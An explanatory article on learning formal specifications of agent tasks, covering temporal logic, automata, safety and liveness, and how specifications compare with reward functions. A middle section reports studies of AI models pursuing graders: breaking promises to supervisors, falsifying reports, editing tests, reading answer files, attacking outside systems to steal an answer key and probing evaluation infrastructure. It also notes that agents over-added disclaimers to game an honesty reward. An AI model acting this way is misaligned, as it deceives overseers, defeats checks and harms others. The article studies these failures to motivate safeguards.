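# Learning formal specifications of agent tasks for safe and reliable AI

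## What a formal specification of a task is

A formal specification of a task uses a language with exact meaning to define which courses of behaviour are acceptable. Computer scientists developed the main ideas in the 1970s and 1980s to prove that programs do what they should. AI researchers later used these ideas to specify what agents should do. An agent is a system that chooses a sequence of actions, such as a delivery robot or a language model that can run code and send email. Writing a specification by hand is hard even for experts, so since the late 2010s a number of researchers have worked on learning specifications from demonstrations of the task, behaviour labelled good or bad, or written instructions. Some of these researchers think learned specifications would make AI systems safer and more reliable. Judging that claim requires an exact idea of what is to be learned, which can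 be explained using a very simple robot as an example.

### A robot and its traces

Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, described a robot that moves over a grid of coloured tiles, one tile north, south, east or west at a time. Yellow tiles are chargers, red tiles are lava, blue tiles are water and brown tiles dry the robot off. Its task has three rules:

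- The robot must recharge.
- It must never touch lava.
- If it has been in water, it must dry off before it recharges.

The *state* is whatever matters about the world at one moment, which here is just the tile under the robot. An *action* is one of the four moves. A *trace* is the sequence of states and actions in one run. If S is the set of states and A the set of actions, a trace of τ steps is an element of (S × A)^τ. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues define a *specification* as any subset φ of those traces, and a trace satisfies the specification if it belongs to φ.

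Because a specification is a set, specifications can be combined with set operations. The intersection of two specifications means "do both", the union means "do at least one", and the complement means "don't". The robot's full task is the intersection of three sets, one per rule, and an engineer can write, inspect or replace each of them separately. The members of a specification are also unranked. A robot that reaches the charger on its fourth step and one that reaches it on its fortieth have both done the task, and anyone who cares about the difference has to put a deadline into the specification.

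Listing the set member by member is impractical even for a toy task. A five-by-five grid with four moves has 100 state-action pairs, so there are 100^10, or 10^20, sequences of ten steps, though most of them are physically impossible. People therefore need a compact notation for describing the right set.

### Atomic propositions and the labelling function

The usual notations do not mention tiles or coordinates. They start from *atomic propositions*, which are basic yes-or-no statements about one moment. Four of them will do for the robot: *lava*, *water*, *dryer* and *charger*, each true when the robot stands on a tile of that kind. A *labelling function* takes a state of the world and returns the set of propositions that hold in it. On the grid it is a lookup from colour to word. A run in which the robot crosses an ordinary tile, wades through water, crosses another ordinary tile, dries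 off and recharges then becomes

∅, {water}, ∅, {dryer}, {charger}

where ∅ means that none of the four propositions holds. With four propositions there are 2^4 = 16 possible sets at each step. Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, call each such set a letter, so that a trace is a word over a 16-letter alphabet. (The word "trace" covers both the raw record and the labelled one. Which is meant is nearly always clear.)

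The choice of propositions limits what any later formula can express. With these four, no formula can distinguish a robot that moves along the edge of the lava from one that keeps well away. Every later step also relies on the labels being correct. This is harmless on coloured tiles, but a household robot has to get its labels from a camera, and those labels can be wrong.

### LTLf

The standard language for finite traces is *linear temporal logic on finite traces* (LTLf), and its standard account is De Giacomo and Vardi's *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (2013). LTLf has the same grammar as an older logic, LTL, whose traces are infinite. *Time to Reason* (2026) points out that finite traces are the more natural choice in fields such as planning, because a plan ends.

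Formulas come from this grammar, in which p is any atomic proposition:

φ ::= p | ¬φ | φ ∧ φ | X φ | φ U φ

The symbols ¬ and ∧ are "not" and "and", X is "next" and U is "until". Whether a formula holds depends on the position in the trace, counted from 0:

- p holds at position i if the label set at i contains p.
- ¬φ holds at i if φ does not, and φ ∧ ψ holds at i if both parts do.
- X φ holds at i if there is a position i + 1 and φ holds there. At the last position every formula that begins with X is therefore false.
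- φ U ψ holds at i if ψ holds at some position j, with j no earlier than i, and φ holds at every position from i up to but not including j.

A trace satisfies a formula if the formula holds at position 0. "Or" (∨) and "if … then" (→) are defined from "not" and "and" in the usual way. "Eventually φ", written F φ, abbreviates true U φ. "Always φ", written G φ, abbreviates ¬F ¬φ, which means that φ never fails.

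The exact clauses are useful because readers can check the English explanations against them. De Giacomo and Vardi's English sentence explaining "until" has its two halves reversed, but the formal clause further down the page gives the correct meaning.

Now the robot's rules.

**F charger.** "At some point the robot is on a charger."

**G ¬lava.** "At every moment the robot is off the lava."

The formula `G (water → (G ¬charger ∨ (¬charger U dryer)))` means that whenever the robot is in water, from then on it either never visits a charger or stays off chargers until it reaches a drying tile.

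The last formula can't be shortened to G (water → (¬charger U dryer)), because "until" requires its second half to come true eventually. The short version therefore requires the robot to dry off after every contact with water, even if it never visits a charger again. A robot that recharges and then ends its run in water violates the short formula but satisfies the long one. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues avoid this problem by using operators that refer to the past. Their formula requires that whenever the robot is on a charger and has at some time been in water, it has not been in water since it last stood on a drying tile. On a grid where no tile has two colours, the same traces satisfy their formula and the long one above.

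Formulas can also change meaning when they move from infinite traces to finite ones. The formula G F charger requires that, at every step, the robot is on a charger then or at some later step. In LTL, this means that the robot recharges infinitely often. In LTLf, as De Giacomo and Vardi show, it means only that the robot is on a charger at the last step, because the last step has no later steps. A formula copied from an LTL textbook may therefore express an unintended requirement when used in LTLf.

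### A formula as an automaton

For every LTLf formula there is a *deterministic finite automaton* that accepts exactly the traces satisfying the formula. *Mimicking Behaviors in Separated Domains* (2022) lists the parts of such an automaton: an alphabet of label sets, a finite set of states, a starting state, a transition function that gives the next state for each state and label set, and a subset of accepting states. The automaton reads the trace one label set at a time and accepts it if the automaton is in an accepting state when the trace ends.

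The drying rule needs three states, which are states of the automaton and not of the grid.

| Current state | reads {water} | reads {dryer} | reads {charger} | reads anything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry (start, accepting) | Wet | Dry | Dry | Dry |
| Wet (accepting) | Wet | Dry | Failed | Wet |
| Failed | Failed | Failed | Failed | Failed |

Take the run from before: ∅, {water}, ∅, {dryer}, {charger}. The automaton starts in Dry and passes through Dry, Wet, Wet, Dry, Dry. It accepts. Now let the robot skip the drying tile: ∅, {water}, ∅, ∅, {charger}. The automaton passes through Dry, Wet, Wet, Wet, Failed, and it rejects. (Lava falls under "anything else" here. A robot that walks into the lava keeps the drying rule perfectly well, which is one reason for having the other rules.)

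These two runs also show why the drying rule needs memory. Both end on the same yellow tile, but one is fine and the other is a violation, so a check based only on the robot's current tile can't distinguish them. The difference is in what happened several steps earlier, which the automaton records in its state. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues count two bits of history: whether the robot is wet, and whether it has ever recharged while wet. Two bits would make four states, but three are enough, because once the robot has recharged while wet, it no longer matters whether it is still wet. An automaton for all three rules together needs five states: one for each combination of wet or dry and charged or not yet charged, plus Failed.

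An engineer who already knows which piece of history matters could add "wet" to the description of the world, and then the current state would suffice. A learner given only demonstrations does not have this knowledge. If it stores the entire history to avoid missing anything, the number of states grows exponentially with the length of the run.

Checking one recorded trace against an automaton takes one table lookup per step. Deciding whether at least one trace satisfies a formula can be much harder. This problem is PSPACE-complete, so it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, though *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces* (2026) notes that it becomes NP-complete when the traces have bounded length.

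Automata can also express more than LTLf can. A two-state automaton can check whether a trace has an even number of steps, but De Giacomo and Vardi show that no LTLf formula can express this property. The specification is the set of traces, and formulas and automata are two ways to describe such a set.

### Safety and liveness

"Never touch lava" is a *safety* property, which states that something will not happen, while "recharge" is a *liveness* property, which states that something must happen. Lamport (1977) introduced these terms in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*. Later authors usually describe safety as "something bad never happens" and liveness as "something good eventually happens".

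*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) gave exact definitions of safety and liveness for infinite executions. A property is a safety property if every execution that violates it has an identifiable point after which no continuation can satisfy the property. A property is a liveness property if every finite beginning has some continuation that satisfies it. By these definitions, G ¬lava is a safety property, since one step onto a red tile violates it permanently. The drying rule in its long form is also a safety property, and entering the Failed state, which has no exit, marks the point of violation. F charger is a liveness property because the robot could still visit a charger, however long it has gone without doing so.

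Many requirements combine safety and liveness. Alpern and Schneider give "until" as their example, and the short version of the drying rule fits it well. The rule forbids recharging while wet, which is safety, and requires an eventual visit to a drying tile, which is liveness. Alpern and Schneider also prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Given a property P, the safety part is the smallest safety property that contains P. The liveness part is P together with all executions outside the safety part. An execution in both parts must therefore be in P. The liveness part is a liveness property because any beginning either can be continued into P or has only continuations outside the safety part, and both kinds of continuation are in the liveness part.

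The term "liveness" fits finite traces less well, and De Giacomo and Vardi put it in quotation marks. Strictly, no finite run can refute a liveness property, but a finite trace has a last step, and a robot that has not recharged by then has failed. Safety and liveness still differ in practice, because a monitor can report a violation as soon as the robot enters the lava but can confirm a failure to recharge only when the run ends.

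A specification made only of safety properties is also too easy to satisfy. The software newsletter *Computer Things* points out that a system that does nothing satisfies every safety property. If the robot stays on its first ordinary tile, it never burns and never recharges wet, so only F charger requires it to move.

### Rewards, policies, test suites and constitutions

A formal specification differs from other ways of telling an agent, or the people who build it, what the agent should do because a mechanical procedure can determine whether any given trace complies with it.

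A *reward function* assigns numbers to an agent's steps, and training pushes the agent towards a high total. A computer can work out the total for any trace, but someone would still have to choose the number that separates acceptable traces from unacceptable ones. In *Specifications from Demonstrations*, Vazquez-Chanlatte (2022) argues that there is no general way to choose it for rewards that depend only on the current state. Converting a set of acceptable traces into a reward function is simple, because the function just gives 1 to a complete trace in the set and 0 to any other.

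A *policy* is the rule by which the agent picks its next action, while a specification describes which behavior is acceptable. If the robot's policy takes it round the north side of the lava but it goes round the south side, it has departed from the policy and still done its task. Many policies can satisfy the same specification, and engineers can use planning algorithms to compute one of them from the specification.

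*Test suites* come closer, because a test passes or fails mechanically. But each test covers only one situation that somebody thought of. Lamport pointed out that programs with several processes running at once have too many possible orders of execution to test exhaustively. The three-state table above defines a verdict for every trace of every length, including those no tester would have imagined. It does not show that the robot will behave well on all of them, which has to be established separately.

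Today, formal specifications are most likely to be confused with the prose documents in which AI companies set out how their models should behave, partly because one of these is called the Model Spec. OpenAI published its current version on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents it as a "public description" of wanted behaviour, organised around five values, and stresses good judgment in situations that a model's instructions do not address. One of the values is care, which includes following relevant social and professional norms, according to the summary in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Suppose a model drafts a curt dismissal letter at a manager's request. Two careful readers of the transcript may disagree about whether it respected the relevant professional norms, and no algorithm can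 determine which of them is right. "Formal" seems to mean official when OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the document a "formal framework". When OpenAI has measured how well its models follow the document, it has done so by sampling. According to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, the company released a set of evaluation prompts alongside an earlier version, which in the terms used here is a test suite for a prose standard.

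Anthropic's counterpart is a constitution for its Claude models. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), in *Claude's Constitution*, describe it as an account of the company's intentions for Claude's values and behaviour, with a crucial role in training. Those intentions include Claude being honest and acting according to good values. The wording is deliberately loose. Anthropic wants its models "to apply broad principles rather than mechanically following specific rules" because they will meet situations nobody foresaw, according to a statement quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Updates Claude's 'Constitution' in Response to Rising Ethical Concerns*. This is a serious reason, and it is close to the opposite of the reason for writing G ¬lava. An occasional sentence in such documents might translate into a formula, but the documents as a whole would not.

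### From programs to agents

*The Temporal Logic of Programs* (Pnueli, 1977) introduced temporal logic to computer science. Earlier work on correctness had dealt mostly with programs that take an input, compute an answer and stop. An operating system is not supposed to stop, so Pnueli needed a way to state that it behaves correctly while it runs, for instance that it eventually grants every request. He reduced most such statements to two notions, invariance (a property holds throughout) and eventuality (whenever one situation arises, another eventually follows). He noted that his definition of a system also covered programs that drive robots, but his examples were all ordinary software. Researchers in AI planning later used the same logic to state goals that extend over time.

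Much software has no written specification, so researchers began to learn specifications. Some inferred them from the recorded behaviour of existing programs, an approach called specification mining. Others learned them by querying the system. Roy and Huang trace their own method to L*, Dana Angluin's algorithm for learning an automaton through queries. Engineers have since applied L* widely to software and hardware.

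The 2017 paper with the robot is part of a shift from specifying what a program does to specifying what someone wants an agent to do. The evidence for this is poorer, because a person demonstrating a task in an uncertain world sometimes slips. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues noted that earlier methods for learning logical specifications from examples did not allow for such noise. In the 2022 thesis, Vazquez-Chanlatte explained moving from specification mining to demonstrations by noting that many systems have no specification at all, and that often the only hint of what anyone intended is how an agent already behaves.

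## The argument for learning specifications

The claim that learned specifications would make AI systems safer depends on six premises:

1. AI systems fail when their objective is implicit or wrong.
2. People can state the behaviour they want, or an important part of it, as a set of acceptable traces.
3. A learner can recover that statement from evidence that people are able to supply.
4. People can tell whether the recovered statement is what they meant.
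5. Engineers can build a system to satisfy the statement, prove that it does, or check it while it runs.
6. A system that satisfies the statement behaves acceptably in the world.

Suppose a company uses a language-model agent to tidy its servers and wants the agent never to delete a file without backing it up first.

Premise 1 gives the company a reason to worry about its backups. If the agent's reward is the amount of disk space it frees, it has no incentive to keep them. If training reliably gave agents the aims their developers intended, a formal rule about backups would still be useful for audits, but the files' safety would not depend on it.

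Premise 2 gives the learner something to learn. The backup rule is easy to state as the set of traces in which each deletion comes after a backup of the same file. "Keep the servers tidy" is much harder to state this way. Premise 2 allows for this with the words "an important part of it", since the company can use a formula for backups and another method for tidiness. The argument fails only for tasks where people can state nothing important as a set of traces.

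If premise 3 holds, the company can learn the rule from the logs of careful administrators at work. If it fails, a specialist has to write the formula by hand, but the later steps still work. Premise 4 is needed because the learner can make bad inferences. If the administrators happened never to delete anything on a Friday, a learner might conclude that the rule forbids Friday deletions, and somebody has to notice the mistake. If nobody can, the company could still use the learned rule to flag unusual runs for human review, but a proof that the agent obeys the rule would give little assurance, because the rule might be wrong.

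Premise 5 allows software to use the description to block any delete command that has no backup before it. Without this premise, the company could still learn from the logs afterwards which files it had lost. Premise 6 connects the trace to the world. The proposition *backed up* might be true in the trace because the backup command ran, even though the disk was full and the copy is empty. If the agent then deletes the original, it has satisfied the rule but the file is lost. If premise 6 fails, the company is guaranteed only that its files are safe provided the labels are right.

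### Evidence that models pursue the score

Much of the best evidence for premise 1 dates from 2026. AI companies train language models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, an automated *grader* scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model might learn the task its developers intended, or it might learn to work out what the grader rewards. The two kinds of model act the same way as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, so observers can't tell them apart.

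Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two possibilities by changing what models believed about the grader. They made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented news articles, memos and academic papers. In the first copy's documents, the grader prefers one style of Python code and users prefer the opposite style. The second copy's documents reverse the preferences. No document depicts an AI model acting on them, so the copies have no behaviour to imitate. Both copies then do coding tasks. If f is a style, G the grader and D the other party, the measure is

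(rate of f when G prefers f and D prefers ¬f) − (rate of f when G prefers ¬f and D prefers f)

A positive number means that the model sides with the grader. The two parties must conflict because, in early trials with one party at a time, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that EU law favoured a certain style. It inferred that the leadership must endorse EU law, and adopted the style.

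Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four successive versions of o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. All four came from a training run aimed at capabilities, without safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the grader's influence on the model grew from the earliest version to the latest, whether the opposing party was users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. In conflicts that didn't involve the grader, the balance between the two parties changed little. The growth in the grader's influence was clear on some evaluations but doubtful on others.

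The experiments also tested honesty, because the style of a loop is harmless. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needs to finish the work. The late version broke its promise 87% of the time after training on documents in which the grader rewards finishing and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. It did so 9% of the time when the documents reversed these preferences. The early version's rates were 40% and 24%. The late version's 87% is close to its rate before training on any of the documents, so the large change came from the belief that the grader rewards honesty. A second task, which tempts the model to falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern.

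To validate the measure, the researchers tried it on models with known habits. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two models in a way that taught them *reward hacking*, which means earning the reward while defeating its purpose. These models edited the tests meant to check their code. In one, based on OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, the average gap in the grader's favour was 86 percentage points, against 33 for the original. In the other, based on Kimi K2.5, the gap was 15 points, against 2 for the original. Reward hacking differs from reward-seeking, as the researchers explain in a shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026). A model may skip difficult tests out of habit without representing a grader.

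The method worked less well on a model trained to please users, where its results pointed slightly towards the grader on three of four evaluations. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that model, which is plausible, but the changes between versions of o3 are still more trustworthy than the absolute size of any gap. Those changes, however, come from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks.

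To test what a flawed objective does to a model, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic trained a large Claude model on 80 real training environments that they knew to be hackable, as described in *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker*. In simulations, the trained model attacked other companies' systems to steal an answer key, even after describing those systems as real. The starting model never made such attacks. The trained model appeared aligned where there was no clear grader, so it would have passed many ordinary safety tests. The researchers chose flawed environments to represent a developer who had not worked to prevent reward hacking.

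Agents already in use cheat too. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang et al., 2026) gave nine current agents difficult assignments along with an opportunity to cheat. In one, the agent has to work out from visual clues where someone took a photograph, and the image's metadata points to a file containing the coordinates. The agent counts as cheating only if it tries to read the file. Averaged over ten kinds of task, Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest cheating score, 11.2%, and Grok 4.7 had the highest, 77.9%. Even Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 62% of its attempts at mathematical research. In a protein-design task, Claude Opus 5 reasoned that it shouldn't look at a colleague's submission, then opened the file in its next command.

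Phan and colleagues found that two older models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, cheated less than three newer ones on matched tasks. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found no clear relationship between cheating and capability in its tests of hacking skill, where a model has to find a hidden string of characters without leaving the permitted area. According to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model tested sometimes tried to cheat. One model, working on a task that a configuration error had made impossible, ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own evaluation systems. AISI attributes the differences between models largely to how developers train them, which would explain why newer models don't cheat more in every set of tests.

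Some of this cheating may come from unclear instructions. When Phan and colleagues replaced a request to beat the best chess algorithms with a request to demonstrate chess ability against other players, cheating fell sharply. This supports the "implicit" half of premise 1. But adding "Don't cheat!" or a reminder to submit one's own work often reduced cheating without ending it, and Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more after the reminder. Some actions that AISI counted as cheating broke rules the task stated explicitly. Explicit rules still need enforcement, which is why the argument also needs premise 5.

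### Why learn a specification instead of writing one

Formal verification, the most ambitious form of premise 5, requires a specification. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016, last revised 2020) describes verification as a procedure that takes a model S of the system, a model E of its environment, and a property Φ, and determines whether S satisfies Φ in E. If it doesn't, the procedure usually produces a counterexample, a trace that violates Φ. The paper's example is a car with automatic emergency braking, where Φ requires the car to keep a safe distance from everything else on the road. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) cites the operating-system kernel seL4 as a success of this approach. seL4 was mathematically checked against a formal specification, which provides a strong guarantee against crashes and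 unsafe operations.

Most agents have no formal specification Φ, which makes any argument about verifying them moot, as Vazquez-Chanlatte observes in the 2022 thesis. Machine-learning engineers usually have labelled data instead, which Seshia and colleagues call "data as specification". The labels give the right answer only for the cases in the data set, whereas a formal specification determines whether any possible trace is acceptable. One way to obtain such a specification is to learn it from the labelled data.

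Experts often get Φ wrong when they write it by hand, which is the obvious alternative to learning it. Seshia and colleagues note that good specifications are hard to produce even in fields where verification has worked well. For example, an expert could easily write the short version of the robot's drying rule, which looks right but rejects some harmless runs. Someone who made this mistake could probably still drive the robot correctly, and a learner can use that driving as evidence.

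Vazquez-Chanlatte also argues that specifications help with communication. A car at a busy junction needs to infer what a pedestrian is assuming, for instance that two vehicles won't enter at once, and regulators need to know what the car is trying to do. A policy copied from human drivers might behave well, but it would not give regulators a statement of the car's task to examine. Vazquez-Chanlatte adds that an explicit set of acceptable behaviours stays the same when the surroundings change, whereas a learned reward can lead a robot into lava after someone removes a charger.

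Vazquez-Chanlatte warns in the same thesis that formal specifications are "by no means a panacea", and that specifying the wrong behaviour remains possible, "if not inevitable". Learning replaces one source of error with another. A person writing a formula may misuse "until", while a learner may choose the wrong one of several specifications that fit the demonstrations, as with the Friday deletions. Vazquez-Chanlatte therefore seeks a probability distribution over plausible specifications, and also develops algorithms that generate demonstrations to teach people what a specification requires, because formal specifications are hard to read. These algorithms support premise 4 only if people who see the demonstrations can recognise a wrong specification.

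Even with a perfect Φ, verification would still depend on the other two inputs. A device driver interacts with its environment only through a well-defined interface, but for a self-driving car it may be impossible to list all the relevant features of the environment. Engineers can allow for what they don't know by letting E include almost any behaviour, but the verifier then reports so many failures that could never happen that it is useless in practice. Seshia and colleagues conclude that, even if every problem of specification and verification were solved, nobody is likely to prove such a system unconditionally safe, so it also needs protection while it runs. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* suggests the more modest aim of verifying that a system acts correctly given the information it has. That makes premise 5 easier to meet but premise 6 harder,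 since a car can act correctly on its information and still hit someone it failed to detect.

### The case for reward models and prose

Someone could accept premise 1 and still think that developers should work on better reward models or better written principles. A learned reward model, which is a network that predicts how people would judge a response, can pick up preferences that nobody knows how to define, and a written principle can rely on a reader's common sense.

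Formulas leave a great deal out. Seshia and colleagues think it is extremely difficult, and perhaps impossible, to formally define a pedestrian, which they would need to do to specify a correct camera system. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues concede that a yes-or-no specification can't express "run as fast as possible". They suggest replacing it with "win the race" in a world where every step carries some risk of losing. The replacement works only if there is such a risk, because a robot with no rivals and no deadline would have no reason to hurry.

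*CheatBench*, which measures cheating, also supports using prose. Phan and colleagues point out that an interviewer expects independent work without listing every forbidden act, and that in practice nobody could complete the list. A formula that forbids an agent to open one answer file is easy to write, but it doesn't cover a second copy elsewhere. Similarly, Anthropic prefers broad principles to specific rules because its models will meet situations nobody foresaw. Translating prose into formulas can also lose its meaning. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, reports a benchmark on which language models preserved the meaning only 24.8% to 34.2% of the time when translating English into a formal planning language.

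This view runs into difficulty because a reward model is itself a grader. Phan and colleagues cite earlier work in which training too hard against a learned reward model made results worse, as measured by a stronger reward model. They also describe a training run that Anthropic rolled back, in part because agents had learned to satisfy a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. Principles written in prose also have to be taught to the model through some kind of training. Dantas and colleagues count Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training models with written principles, as a specification, though it is not a formal one.

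Formality alone does not remove the problem either. If the company with the untidy servers rewards its agent for every trace that satisfies the backup rule, the checker becomes a grader, and an agent that pursues its verdict may make empty backups or tamper with the checker if it can reach it. A formula still helps because people can examine it before the agent acts, and software can use it to block forbidden actions instead of penalizing them afterwards. This is most useful for narrow prohibitions with reliable labels. It helps little with tasks such as writing a tactful letter, so for general-purpose agents premise 2 is credible only as a claim about part of what people want.

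## How specifications differ from reward functions

Premise 2 of the argument is that people can state an important part of what they want as a set of acceptable traces. Most work in reinforcement learning states tasks differently, with a *Markov reward*, which gives each step a number that depends only on what happens at that step. The agent learns to maximise the discounted sum

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

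where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps. The *discount factor* γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. Premise 2 would matter little if a reward function could do the same job equally well.

### A missing charger

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues tested how changing the map affects the behaviour a learned reward produces. They removed the water and drying tiles from the robot's grid, so the task was only to recharge without touching lava. They then applied *inverse reinforcement learning*, which searches for a reward function that explains the demonstrator's behaviour. With a discount factor of 0.69, a robot maximising the learned reward avoided the lava and recharged. But when they removed one charger without changing the reward or discount factor, the route with the highest total reward went through lava, even though a safe route was available.

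For example, an agent might receive a reward of 10 for reaching a charger, which ends the run, −2 for touching lava, and 0 for every other step. All the numbers in this example except the discount factor are invented.

| Route | Discounted total | Verdict of "recharge and never touch lava" |
|---|---|---|
| Safe charger 2 steps away | 10 × 0.69² = 4.76 | acceptable |
| Charger 3 steps away, lava at step 2 | 10 × 0.69³ − 2 × 0.69² = 2.33 | unacceptable |
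| Safe detour, charger 7 steps away | 10 × 0.69⁷ = 0.74 | acceptable |

The robot uses the nearest charger while it is there. Once that charger is gone, the lava route is worth about three times as much as the detour. The right-hand column stays the same, and a robot trying to satisfy the specification takes the detour.

Although the penalty of 2 looks like a prohibition, the robot will still cross lava if that route has the higher total value. On the original map the robot would choose the safe charger even if there were no penalty for lava (4.76 against 3.29), so its behaviour there gives a learner little evidence about how large the penalty should be. Any penalty above 6.9 would keep this robot out of the lava, because a charger one step later is worth only 0.69 × 10. A discount factor of 0.95 would also work, since the detour would then be worth 6.98 and the lava route 6.77. Vazquez-Chanlatte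 and colleagues accept that a different discount factor can correct the behaviour, but they object that a person would have to supervise the correction, which goes against the aim of learning the task automatically.

The comparison somewhat favors specifications. In the experiment with the full task, the specification learner started with the lava rule and inferred only the drying rule, while the reward learner had to infer how bad lava was. A specification learner could also have got the lava rule wrong if it had needed to infer it. The example is better evidence about how to represent a task than about how easily a machine can learn it.

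Rewards designed by hand can have the same weakness. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that some tasks have a suitable Markov reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them, even when the environments share the same states and actions. A designer may therefore need to know exactly where the agent will operate. If the designer can list the possible environments, the paper's algorithm efficiently finds a reward that works in all of them or reports that none exists.

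A change in the environment can still affect how a robot should satisfy its specification. If the floor beside the lava becomes slippery, the robot should take a wider route. Vazquez-Chanlatte describes this as a division of labour, in which the specification separates good behaviour from bad and the environment determines how risky each good behaviour is. This division works only if the labels stay correct on the new map.

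### Combining two tasks

Multiplying a reward function by ten does not change which behaviour scores highest, provided it is the agent's only reward. The scale matters when someone adds another reward.

Suppose the robot earns 10 for recharging, and an engineer adds a penalty of 5 for recharging while wet. The state now records whether the robot is wet, so both rewards are Markov. The nearest charger is three steps away through water, and drying off first makes the journey seven steps long. With the same discount factor, recharging wet is worth (10 − 5) × 0.69³ = 1.64 and drying off first is worth 0.74, so the robot recharges wet. If the penalty is 10, recharging wet is worth nothing and the robot dries off first. On its own, either penalty favours never recharging wet, so an engineer who tested the penalty separately could not tell that 5 was too small.

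Specifications have no scale to get wrong. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues score an acceptable trace ξ as 1 and any other as 0, so "and" takes the smaller of two scores and "or" takes the larger:

(φ and ψ)(ξ) = min(φ(ξ), ψ(ξ))

(φ or ψ)(ξ) = max(φ(ξ), ψ(ξ))

Doing well at one task cannot make up for failing the other, so a robot that recharges while wet scores 1 on recharging, 0 on the drying rule, and 0 on the joint task.

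Taking the minimum of two rewards instead of adding them can change which plan an agent chooses, even when both rewards are yes-or-no. Suppose one plan completes both tasks with probability 0.6 and otherwise completes neither, while a second plan always completes one task and completes the other with probability 0.3. Adding the rewards gives the first plan an average of 1.2 and the second 1.3, so the agent would choose the second. Under "and", which takes the minimum, the averages are 0.6 and 0.3, so the agent would choose the first.

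Because of this strictness, every trace scores 0 when none satisfies both specifications, and the agent has no reason to prefer one to another. A weighted sum would still lead it to act. An engineer may well prefer an explicit failure to a robot that ends up in the lava, but an agent with a nearly flat battery and two conflicting instructions needs some way to choose which to follow.

### Tasks that depend on the past

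The drying rule requires memory, so a Markov reward that depends only on the tiles cannot express it. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) describes a compromise that keeps numerical rewards but adds memory. A *reward machine* is an automaton with a separate reward function for each of its states.

Their main example is an agent that has to bring coffee to an office without breaking any decorations. The machine starts in a state where nothing earns a reward. When the agent picks up coffee, the machine moves to another state, in which reaching the office earns a reward of 1 and ends the run. Breaking a decoration ends the run with no reward. Because the reward for entering the office depends on what the agent did earlier, it is Markov only when each state of the world is paired with a state of the machine. Ordinary learning algorithms work on those pairs.

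If the grid robot's run ends when it first recharges, a machine with the states Dry and Wet is enough for its whole task. Water moves the machine to Wet, and a drying tile moves it back to Dry. Reaching a charger earns 1 in Dry and 0 in Wet, and lava ends the run with 0 in either state. This reward also works when the charger is missing, because the lava route earns 0 and the detour earns 0.69⁷, or about 0.07. So the lava problem came from one particular reward design, and a better one avoids it.

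Reward machines can also speed up learning. An agent that enters the office without coffee earns nothing, but because it has access to the machine, it can work out what the same step would have earned if it had been carrying coffee. Toro Icarte and colleagues feed these hypothetical experiences to the learning algorithm along with the real ones, so by the time the agent finds coffee, it has already learned something about how to reach the office.

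A Markov reward is a reward machine with one state. A reward machine can also encode any LTLf formula, provided the agent knows when the run ends, because every such formula has an equivalent automaton. Its finite memory means a reward machine cannot express rewards that depend on an unlimited count, such as the number of times the agent has visited a tile. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) points out two differences between reward machines and temporal logic. A formula describes what should happen, whereas a reward machine describes how to reward the agent, and formulas for infinite traces can express requirements on endless runs that reward machines cannot.

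Abel and colleagues proved that some tasks need this kind of memory. They described a task as a set of acceptable policies and asked whether some Markov reward gives all of those policies a higher value than every other policy. One of their counterexamples is "always move in the same direction" on a grid where the state is the agent's position. The four acceptable policies are always moving north, always moving south, always moving east and always moving west.

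To see why no Markov reward works, suppose that always going north and always going east were both optimal. Then north and east would both be optimal moves wherever the agent had a choice between them. An agent that zigzagged between the two would never make a worse move than either, so zigzagging would be optimal too. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) turns this reasoning into an exact condition: a set of policies is the optimal set for some Markov reward if and only if a list of permitted actions for each state describes it. No such list can describe "same direction", because whether east is permitted depends on the agent's earlier moves. With a proposition for each direction, temporal logic can state the task in one line:

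G north ∨ G south ∨ G east ∨ G west

Abel and colleagues also generated random sets of acceptable policies, 200 for each setting, in environments that mostly had four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets could not be expressed by any Markov reward function, and the proportion of such sets grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. Because the sets were generated at random rather than drawn from tasks that anyone wanted done, the experiment gives little idea of how often the problem arises in practice.

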